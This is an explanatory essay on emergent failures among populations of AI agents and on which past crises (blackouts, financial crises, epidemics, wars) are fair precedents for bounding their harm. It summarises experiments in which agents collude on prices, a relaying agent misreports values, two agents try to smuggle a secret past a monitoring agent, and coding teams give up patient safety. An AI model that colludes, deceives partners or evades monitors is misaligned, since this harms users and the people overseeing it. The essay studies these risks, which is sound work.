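# Which past collective failures are fair precedents for failures among AI agents

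## AI agent populations and the use of past crises to limit expected harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as trading, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools like a web browser or a company's ordering software. More and more of them deal with other agents. In a typical arrangement, one agent breaks a user's request into subtasks and passes these to specialised agents, often from different companies (Anita Srinivasan, Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog, 2026). Governments have begun to take an interest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives Australia's industry department a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries.

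An agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents that belong to different parties and affect one another's inputs and results. For example, the trading agents of a hundred firms form an ecosystem because each reacts to prices that the others move. An emergent failure is harm that arises from the agents' interactions, and it can happen even when no single agent is faulty or malicious.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a commuting experiment in which 50 agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. If n agents take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly. Before each choice, every agent received the same tip, which named the road with less traffic the day before. With the tip alone, the average trip took 64 minutes. When the tip came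 with a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see it and might switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents then took the same road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the busy road could cut the trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 by switching alone, but hardly any did, and the jam was still there after 100 rounds.

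None of these agents malfunctioned. Each made a guess about the others that would have been sensible if the others had not made the same guess. The result depends on who is driving. Agents from two other model families also tended to avoid the recommended road but did not settle on the other one, and twelve groups of human volunteers stayed close to an even split.

### Evidence that groups fail where single agents do not

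Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 risks of this general sort in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Each test was a small simulated market or workplace with fixed rules, in which agents held roles such as seller, planner or auditor. The researchers set the criterion for failure beforehand. They repeated each condition several times and changed one feature of the interaction, such as what the agents were told about a colleague's standing.

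One of the tests shows an emergent failure in a simple setup. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round. If their requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/total)². When all five ask for 8 units, the total is 40 and each gets 2. If they had all asked for 4, each would have got 4. The agents saw the results after every round and still requested more than 20 units in total. Telling them to put avoiding overload first reduced the loss but never eliminated it.

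In another test, three sellers with identical goods and a unit cost of 10 set prices over ten rounds and could message each other. Competition should push the price down towards 10, so the researchers counted a run as collusion if prices climbed or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, none of five when the instructions recommended long-term thinking, and three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient personality. No instruction mentioned collusion. Each version had only five runs, so the differences between them mean little, but the finding that collusion occurred at all is more solid.

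The most dramatic figures come from a simulated clinic where five agents handle a patient's case in sequence. The researchers scripted the third agent, a senior doctor, to recommend the wrong treatment. The last two agents ignored the bad advice in all ten runs. When the researchers told those two that the doctor was highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong, all ten runs ended with the wrong treatment. This is a failure of safeguards around one faulty agent, so it fits the definition of emergent failure only loosely. So does a test with two exploring drones, where the drone that relayed information to its partner had a private incentive to mislead. It misreported in all eight runs, altering 56% of the values on average.

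Some of the explanations are less well supported than the counts. In a news-checking test, a summarising agent declared a false story true in six of ten runs, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it gave in to a misguided majority. But by their own tally, more agents called the story fake than true in four of those six runs. Not every risk materialised. Two agents that tried to smuggle a secret number past a monitoring agent failed in all ten runs.

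Only one of these tests compares the group with a model working alone. The researchers gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to "Springfield", and by itself it always asked what the user meant. When it was placed in a chain where one agent plans and others book or trade, it never asked in any of four scenarios. The planner picked a Springfield and passed it on. The planner acts first, so its job description may explain this as much as the presence of other agents does. The models that Huang and colleagues name, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind current ones.

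In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues published *Aligning AI Teams*, an experiment with newer models and a fuller comparison. They gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, with every agent running on the same model. The first job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a patient whose sepsis is missed dies. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 people, the fewest that could meet the 95% target, while discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

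On three of the five models, the teams gave up far more safety. Their programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's by 59 percentage points on Claude Mythos Preview, 36 on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 the gap was only about 1 and 5 points. (To call the gap a failure, one has to accept the single agent's trade-off as the right one, which is the standard that the researchers adopt.)

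Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to hold back when others could also act. The manager divides the job into eight modules. A coder with one module may never run the whole program on patient data and so not see that it misses cases, or may see the problem but treat it as another coder's responsibility. To check this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. After adjusting for differences between models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After also adjusting for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

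A regression like that cannot prove cause on its own, but the results of the remedies support the same conclusion. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. Adding both a safety lead and a written safety specification brought teams back to the single agent's level on all five. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

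The second job, building a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against page views, weakens this account somewhat. Mythos Preview had the widest gap on sepsis but the narrowest here, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models come from Anthropic, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other companies' models.

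*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to studying an agent ecosystem than work on teams with a single owner, because each of its agents serves a different user. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everybody achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything also fell, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Better instructions can fix much of this. In a setting where patients' agents compete for urgent clinic appointments, the strongest set of standing instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

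Agents are also more alike than people are, so when one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same moment, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. It also describes an experiment with job queues on a system of limited capacity, where the agents set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

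All these failures happened in controlled experiments, and most led to no loss worse than points or simulated minutes. They are good evidence that agents can fail as a group, but they don't show how large such a failure could become outside experiments. To estimate that, people have to look at systems with a longer record.

### Where the precedents come from

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they ought to compete). It then goes through seven factors that can cause these failures. One factor is network effects. A network is a set of connected nodes, such as people, firms or power stations, and a node can pass every test in isolation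 and still do harm once it is connected to others.

A small experiment illustrates this. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions based on the latest version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though a single rewrite would have looked harmless.

Hammond and colleagues give examples from outside AI, including power-grid blackouts, flash crashes (sudden plunges in market prices), ecosystem collapse, and political unrest and conflict. Flash crashes are a type of financial crisis, and war is the most destructive form of political conflict. The list omits epidemics, but the same chapter covers malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, which are easy to compare to a disease.

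Hammond and colleagues also expect networks of AI agents to differ from earlier networks in three ways. They may be much larger, because software is quick and easy to copy. Their interactions may be much faster, because agents transmit and act on information at machine speed. Their connections may also be denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more kinds of partner than a specialised system can. The report uses past cases to show how networks fail, not to estimate or set an upper limit on the harm that a failure of AI agents would do.

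### The argument from past crises to a limit on harm

It is a short step, all the same, from the list of precedents to such a limit:

1. Emergent failures among AI agents resemble past systemic crises.
2. The worst of those crises did limited and mostly recoverable damage.
3. So emergent failures among AI agents will do limited and mostly recoverable damage too.

The argument relies on a reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to estimate its odds or expected size from them. For example, an insurer prices fire cover for a new house from the record of similar houses. Choosing the set is an old difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem. The implied bound of a class is the greatest harm one would expect from a new failure if it behaved like the worst cases in that class. If C is the class and h(x) is the harm that past case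 x did, the implied bound is the largest value of h(x) for any x in C. Adding cases to C can raise this bound but never lower it.

Step 2 doesn't specify which class of crises "those crises" refers to, and whether it is true depends on which class the speaker has in mind. Even the same fault can do different harm in different systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of a computer virus that strikes both an electricity grid and a gas network. The grid goes down, but the gas network still has gas in its pipes.

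The assumption that past crises did limited, recoverable damage seems true of blackouts. Power usually comes back within hours or days, and people can replace most of what they lost in the meantime. The assumption also holds for the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, but it holds less well for financial crises as a whole, since the Great Depression lasted for years. It is false for epidemics and wars. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, and the worst wars killed tens of millions of people. Ecological collapses can do damage that is limited in extent but permanent, such as the extinction of a species. The implied limit on harm therefore depends on the precedent chosen, and ranges from some days without electricity for blackouts to tens of millions of deaths for the Second World War.

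## How to decide which past events count as similar

Choosing a reference class is hard because every event belongs to many classes. The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1866 with a made-up example, in which nine in ten Englishmen who live in Madeira are worse off for it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from living there. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so Madeira will probably harm him if he is classed with the first group and help him if he is classed with the second. Both statistics can be true because they describe different groups, but his doctor still has to make a single prediction about whether living there would help him.

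Suppose an event belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other. The reference class problem arises when some outcome is more common in one class than in the other. Data can show how often the outcome happens in each class, but not its probability for that single event.

Smith's doctor could look up what happened to other Englishmen with tuberculosis. In the mid-20th century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the general rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Life insurers do roughly this when they group customers by age, sex and medical history but stop before the groups get too small. If nobody has kept records on Englishmen with tuberculosis, however, the doctor still has to choose between the two broader classes, and Reichenbach's rule gives no reason to prefer either.

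The rule is even less help with an event that has no past cases. The narrowest class for a large failure in an agent ecosystem would be earlier large failures in agent ecosystems, and none are on record. An analyst therefore has to widen the class until it includes recorded events, and can do so in several ways. The class takes in blackouts if widened to networks that pass load between their parts, epidemics if widened to things that copy themselves, and wars if widened to rivals with opposed aims. Each of these wider classes is in some sense the "next narrowest".

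The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects both frequentism, the theory that an event's probability is its frequency in some class, and most of its rivals. On the classical theory, one calculates a probability by counting equally possible outcomes, so the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, a probability measures how far some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes. On the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features one counts as part of the set-up.

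Some subjectivists avoid the reference class problem by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief and asking only that the person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Hájek objects that such a theory leaves it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide action. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who calls a patient's probability a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

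Data can resolve the problem when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, give the example of a hospital with two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both models have passed every test so far, but their estimates differ for many patients. Suppose the hospital takes the patients for whom model A's estimate is at least 5 percentage points above model B's and counts how many were readmitted. Whatever the count, at least one model must be wrong about this group by 2.5 points or more on average.

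The hospital corrects that model and looks for the next group on which the two disagree. Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a certain amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, with the models agreeing about nearly every patient. Roth and Tolbert roughly calculate that 34,000 records would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within 5 points of each other on 95% of patients.

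This works because the hospital knows what happened to thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert say the problem remains for a single case, and the first large failure among AI agents would be a single case. If one analyst expects it to resemble a blackout and another expects it to resemble an epidemic, they have no record of past agent failures they could use to tell which of them is further off.

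### Reference class forecasting

People who plan large building projects have turned the use of past cases into a formal method called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were distributed.
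3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely result.

The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why plans are too optimistic. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Its members had based their guess on the details of their own project, which Kahneman calls taking the inside view. The outside view, which relies on the record of similar cases, was much more accurate.

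The outside view has a good record for ordinary projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method, and most of the studies that compared it with conventional forecasts found it more accurate. It also gives planners usable numbers. For example, past data on railways suggest adding 40% to the first estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance.

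The method works less well when the match is poor. One study in the review found that it beat its competitors only if the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Another, of 52 projects, found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but shrank the class, which made the results less reliable. Reichenbach's rule has the same difficulty. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) calls the method inapplicable to power plants whose designs are radically different from earlier ones.

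Flyvbjerg also concedes that forecasts based on precedent may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. This is a much bigger problem for someone estimating the worst that a new kind of system could do than for someone budgeting a railway, who mostly needs to know the typical overrun.

The most common complaint, though, is that people pick the reference class that gives the answer they already believe. Forecasters call this reference class tennis, because each side keeps returning the other's class with one of its own. A bear, for example, is both a land mammal, most of which are harmless, and a large predator, most of which are dangerous. Similarly, someone who distrusts climate science can class it as politicised research, while someone who trusts it can class it as mainstream science. Planners can avoid such disputes by agreeing on a class before they know what estimate it will give,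 but this is easy only because nobody doubts that a new railway resembles old railways.

### How much the choice can matter

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at nearly everything. The aim was to find a prior, a starting probability that one adjusts using more specific evidence. The prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes.

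The classes themselves differ by almost as much. These are some of the figures for a 50-year period:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 6.69% | 67% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.94% | 6.33% |
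| AI systems to date | Chance that a current system kills 8 billion people | 0.0718% | 0.104% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.056% |

Even within one class, the estimate depends a lot on technical choices. The 6.69% for species is an arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean of the estimates in that class is 0.524%. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a standard one for unknown rates, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, this gives a 0.5/(n + 1) chance that the next invention causes extinction, which is 4.5% if the list has 10 inventions and 0.6% if it has 80. An analyst who lists atomic and hydrogen bombs separately will therefore get a lower risk than one who lists them together,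 even though they agree about everything that happened.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the summary's geometric mean for AI systems to date, 0.139%, can't be right because it is higher than the highest estimate. Most of the reference classes also concern one very capable AI or kind of AI rather than a population of ordinary agents, so the numbers don't apply to agent ecosystems. But the answer for agent ecosystems is also sensitive to the choice of class.

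Freitas-Groff thinks the method is still useful despite reference class tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of results suggests a reasonable range. The method also shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. In this case, people who think mainly of what humans did to other animals should be more worried than people who think of asteroids. Identifying the comparison seems the most useful of these benefits, because people can then debate whether AGI would affect humans the way humans affected mammoths, instead of debating a number. Answering that question requires looking at causes as well as frequencies.

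### The argument that AI catastrophe has no reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject forecasting from past cases for existential risk, by which they mainly mean human extinction. They argue that such a forecast is accurate only to the extent that the process behind the new event resembles the process behind the old ones. Coin tosses are very similar to each other, since the same physics governs every toss. Car accidents are less similar. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for setting prices. Political events are less similar still. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but one could still compare its exit to other withdrawals from international agreements or to forced changes of currency.

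Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is even harder to compare with past events. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anybody will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

They contrast this with asteroids. No one has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. From these, astronomers can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is trustworthy because large and small asteroids obey the same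 laws.

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. A good record doesn't show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by a common scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts, although that forecaster could be overstating the rarest risks by a factor of thousands.

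Forecasters reply that nobody can avoid estimates of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is an estimate without a number. Leaving out the number makes a claim harder to interpret. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases for likelihood meant, their answers varied widely. Governments also have to plan for other dangers with hardly any precedent, such as nuclear escalation.

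Forecasters add that a number can be useful because it changes as news comes in. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the community's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion.

That example concerns an event a few weeks away, and estimates of AI risk are unlikely to converge in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics spent dozens of hours discussing their differences. The estimates of a typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart. The answer to one of the best questions they found that will be settled by 2030 is expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

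The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a best guess about an unprecedented event can be worth writing down even if it doesn't follow from any record. But the record is the only justification for an implied bound, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection fully applies there. Many failures among AI agents would be much less exotic than extinction, though. A jam of delivery agents or a price spike caused by trading agents might come about in much the same way as a past event, and we can investigate whether it would by studying the processes involved.

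### Comparing causes instead of appearances

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed analysing analogies through two kinds of relation. The first is similarity between the two domains. In the analogy between sound and light, for example, an echo corresponds to a reflection in a mirror, loudness to brightness, and pitch to colour. The second is causal relations within each domain, such as the way the properties of a wave produce its echo or reflection. According to Hesse, an analogy supports a prediction only if the similar features are causally connected to the thing one wants to predict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this analysis a substantial advance, though it notes that current accounts describe the relations within each domain in more detail.

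Outward resemblance isn't necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* mentions engineers who use a model made of moving fluid to predict the stresses that twisting forces will cause in a planned structure. A fluid looks nothing like a steel shaft, but the equations for its flow have the same form as those for the twisting. The engineers can trust the model because of this shared form, but only for quantities that appear in the equations.

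The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a more exact procedure for this sort of reasoning. One first states how the known features of the old case led to the result. One then asks whether there is good reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and whether the new case lacks any feature essential to that connection. If it does, the analogy fails, however many similarities remain.

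Some philosophers doubt that any general procedure is enough to judge an analogy. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's view that every good analogy depends on a particular fact the two cases share, and that philosophers should stop looking for a universal scheme. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view a person who compares AI agents to banks or power stations has to name the fact that justifies the comparison.

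Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, dealt with a similar problem in a 2008 book on how to apply causal findings from one population to another. Aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to the risk in people, toxicologists compare how each species processes the poison. Enzymes in the liver first turn it into a reactive compound, and other enzymes then neutralise some of this compound before it can damage DNA. Rats, mice and people are fairly similar in the first step, but mice are much better at the second. People are more like rats in this respect, so the rat results are the better guide.

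Steel argues that one can tell whether rats are a good model for people without knowing everything about how a poison works in people. It is enough to compare the stages of the process where a difference is likely and would change the result. Later stages are especially informative, because an earlier difference that matters will usually show up in them as well. This answers the objection that if one must already know how the poison works in people to know that rats are a good model, the rats seem unnecessary. The same objection applies to AI agents.

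These ideas lead to a test for whether a past crisis is a fair precedent for failures among AI agents:

1. List the causal steps in the past case, from the event that set it off to the loss that people suffered, including whatever brought it to an end.
2. For each step, check whether agent ecosystems have a counterpart, and how good the evidence for that is.
3. Where there is a difference, ask whether it comes at a step that affects the size of the harm, and whether it would make the harm larger or smaller.

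If the steps agree, the events have a mechanism match, though it can be partial, and the evidence will usually be better for some steps than for others. For instance, the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is direct evidence that many agents can make the same bad choice at the same moment, but weak evidence that agents in general do so, since the result varied between model families.

The test still requires judgement about how much detail to include. A description as vague as "one part fails and then others do" fits blackouts, epidemics and divorces among friends, so it can make almost any events look similar. A description that mentions electrical transformers or lungs is too detailed, because it can't apply to AI agents at all. A sensible rule is to describe each step so that evidence could show that it doesn't happen among agents. "Each failed part passes its load to its neighbours"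 meets this standard because some agents take over the work of failed ones and others don't, and one can find out which do.

The list also has to include any causes of harm that may exist in the agent ecosystem but were absent from the past case. Someone who checks only the steps from the past case will miss them. This is one reason a match is better evidence that a certain kind of failure can happen than that it will stop at a certain size.

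### Reach, severity and duration

To ask which steps affect the size of the harm, it helps to break size down. Let R be the reach of a failure, meaning the number of people or units it touches. Let S be its severity, the average loss for each of them per unit of time, and let D be its duration. Then the total harm is

H = R × S × D.

For example, if a failure cuts power to a million households for six hours, the harm is six million household-hours without power. For deaths, one can take S as the average chance of dying per week among the people affected, and D as the number of weeks the danger lasts, rather than the duration of the loss, which is permanent. This approximation works only while the chance of dying stays small.

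Reach, severity and duration aren't independent. A failure that lasts longer often spreads further, and people who are cut off from something vital may lose far more in the second week than in the first. Still, each factor tends to depend on a different step in the failure. Reach depends on how the failure spreads or how many parties rely on the same thing. Severity depends on what the affected systems were doing, and duration depends on how quickly someone notices the failure and can undo it.

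A past case can therefore be a good guide to one factor and a poor guide to another. A list of historical catastrophes of every kind, like the one the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has used, gives only the total for each, and two catastrophes with the same total may have very little in common. Errors also compound because the factors are multiplied. If a precedent is wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction on each of R, S and D, the estimate of H is off by a factor of a thousand.

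The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a simple example, although it was not an emergent failure, because it came from a fault in one company's product. Many organisations used CrowdStrike's security software. When the company sent out a faulty update, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians often had to repair them one at a time.

Suppose that someone offers this as a precedent for a bad update to an AI model on which many companies' agents run. The first two steps match well. Large numbers of agents depend on a few models, and a provider can change a model for all its customers at once. This is common exposure, the dependence of many actors on one model, data source or supplier, and it makes the outage a reasonable guide to how a failure could reach so many users. (The figure of 8.5 million is no limit, because a popular model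 may have more users than that.)

The third step is different because a crashed computer does nothing, while an agent with a faulty model may keep working and send wrong payments or delete the wrong files. The severity depends on what the agents have permission to do, and the outage is little help in estimating it.

Repair also differs, and is easier in some ways and harder in others. The provider can switch everyone back to the old model from one place, which should be much faster than visiting each machine. But someone has to notice the fault first, and an agent that quietly makes bad decisions is harder to notice than a blank screen. Some of the agent's actions may also be impossible to reverse.

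To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the computers were out of action for two days on average, so that the outage caused a loss of 17 million machine-days. A model failure that affected as many machines equally badly would cause a loss of about 0.7 million machine-days if the provider reversed it within two hours, and 170 million if it went unnoticed for 20 days. The larger of these two losses is 240 times the smaller, and the whole difference comes from duration, for which the outage is a poor precedent. An analyst could still use the outage to think about reach, but would need other evidence on how long people take to detect and undo agents' mistakes.

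## Financial crises: many agents making the same move

The CrowdStrike outage did its damage in one step, since a crashed computer didn't make other computers crash. A financial crisis often starts from common exposure too, but most of the loss comes afterwards, when people who are trying to protect themselves make things worse for each other. It usually goes like this:

1. Many investors rely on the same information, or on the same way of measuring risk.
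2. As a result, they hold similar things.
3. A shock, such as a default or a piece of bad news, makes those things look less safe.
4. Many investors sell, or withdraw their money, at about the same time.
5. Prices fall, because there are few buyers.
6. The fall forces other investors to sell, and prices fall again.

Economists call the last two steps a fire sale, and funds are usually forced to sell because they have borrowed. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million and owes $90 million, and its lenders limit its shares to ten times its own money. If prices fall by 2%, the fund has $98 million of shares but only $8 million of its own money, so it may now hold only $80 million of shares. It has to sell $18 million worth, nearly a fifth of its holdings. If other funds hold the same shares, their sales lower the price again, and all the funds have to recalculate how much they can hold.

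In a bank run, people withdraw money instead of selling. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't repay everybody at once, so a customer who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. In March 2023, customers took about $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and regulators closed it the next day.

Prices can spiral downward without borrowing. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), in October 1987 institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, a family of formulas that called for selling whenever prices fell. On 19 October, the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost about a fifth of its value.

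In such a spiral, a 1% price fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further κ%, which triggers more sales. The total fall is the first fall multiplied by 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ). A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, 0.8 makes it five times as large, and 0.95 makes it twenty times as large. At κ = 1 the sum has no limit. Kohli expects markets to stay well short of that, because selling twice as much lowers the price by less than twice as much, so the feedback weakens as selling increases.

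### Why a larger number of agents does not help

One might expect a market with a thousand agents to be steadier than a market with ten, because individual mistakes should cancel out. How far they cancel depends on how correlated they are. Suppose that n agents each decide how much to sell, that each decision has variance s², and that the correlation between any two agents is r. The sum of their decisions contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average decision:

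s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

If the agents are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r is 0.3, the variance can't fall below 0.3s², however many agents there are. With 1,000 agents it is 0.3007s², about 300 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten agents, which bring the variance down to 0.37s². About 3.3 independent agents (1/0.3007) would give the same variance as these 1,000.

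Kohli applies an equivalent formula to AI agents that manage people's savings. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide. At that concentration, the agents' opinions about shares would vary as much as those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients they served. Spreading the clients evenly over many providers would raise the figure only to 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree. Both figures depend on assumptions, including that clients' personal circumstances account for 40% of the variation in the agents' opinions.

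The correlation r can also change. In Kohli's data on 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, the average correlation between daily share price movements was 0.18 in calm periods and 0.48 in the most volatile ones. By the formula, owning all 20 shares was like owning about 4.5 independent shares in calm periods and 2 in the most volatile ones. Measuring the correlation between AI agents on an ordinary day may therefore underestimate what it would be in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes one way this could happen. If agents defer to each other more under stress, their behaviour becomes correlated even though no outside event hit them all.

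### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured r, or something close to it, for several sets of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, asking all three models gives about as much information as asking 1.2 independent forecasters.

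That comparison probably exaggerates the difference from people. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation between their errors comes from the questions. The range for people also comes from earlier research, whereas a fair test would give both groups the same questions.

Multiple-choice tests show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. This makes voting much less useful. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

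Here too, part of the agreement comes from the test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. For each pair of models, it uses the other models to estimate how often any two wrong models would give the same answer to a given question, then checks whether the pair does so more often. This correction helps show which models resemble each other, but it matters less for someone worried about a crisis, since a situation that leads every model to the same mistake is dangerous whether or not the models are related. It would be more useful to know whether people would make that mistake too.

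Better models may not solve the problem. They make fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining mistakes may be shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

All of this is good evidence for the first step of a financial crisis, in which many parties see the world the same way. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, because an error on a law exam doesn't show how an agent would trade. Kohli cites a finding closer to trading, an estimate that language models extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as people do when forecasting share returns. Agents that do this would tend to expect a falling market to keep falling.

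### Whether agents would run together

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) uses game theory to study how traders decide whether to run or stay. Running earns nothing. Staying costs c and, if there is no crisis, earns b. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run reaches θ, the resilience of the system. Each trader has only a rough private estimate of θ.

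The traders then run whenever their estimates fall below some threshold. A trader at the threshold thinks the share of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from none to all. To that trader, the system therefore seems to have a probability θ of surviving, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when θ = c/b, so a crisis occurs if the system's resilience is below c/b.

Next, Danielsson and Uthemann add speed. An AI agent that decides to run always gets out in time, but a human succeeds only with probability p. If a fraction μ of traders are AI agents, the critical level of resilience becomes

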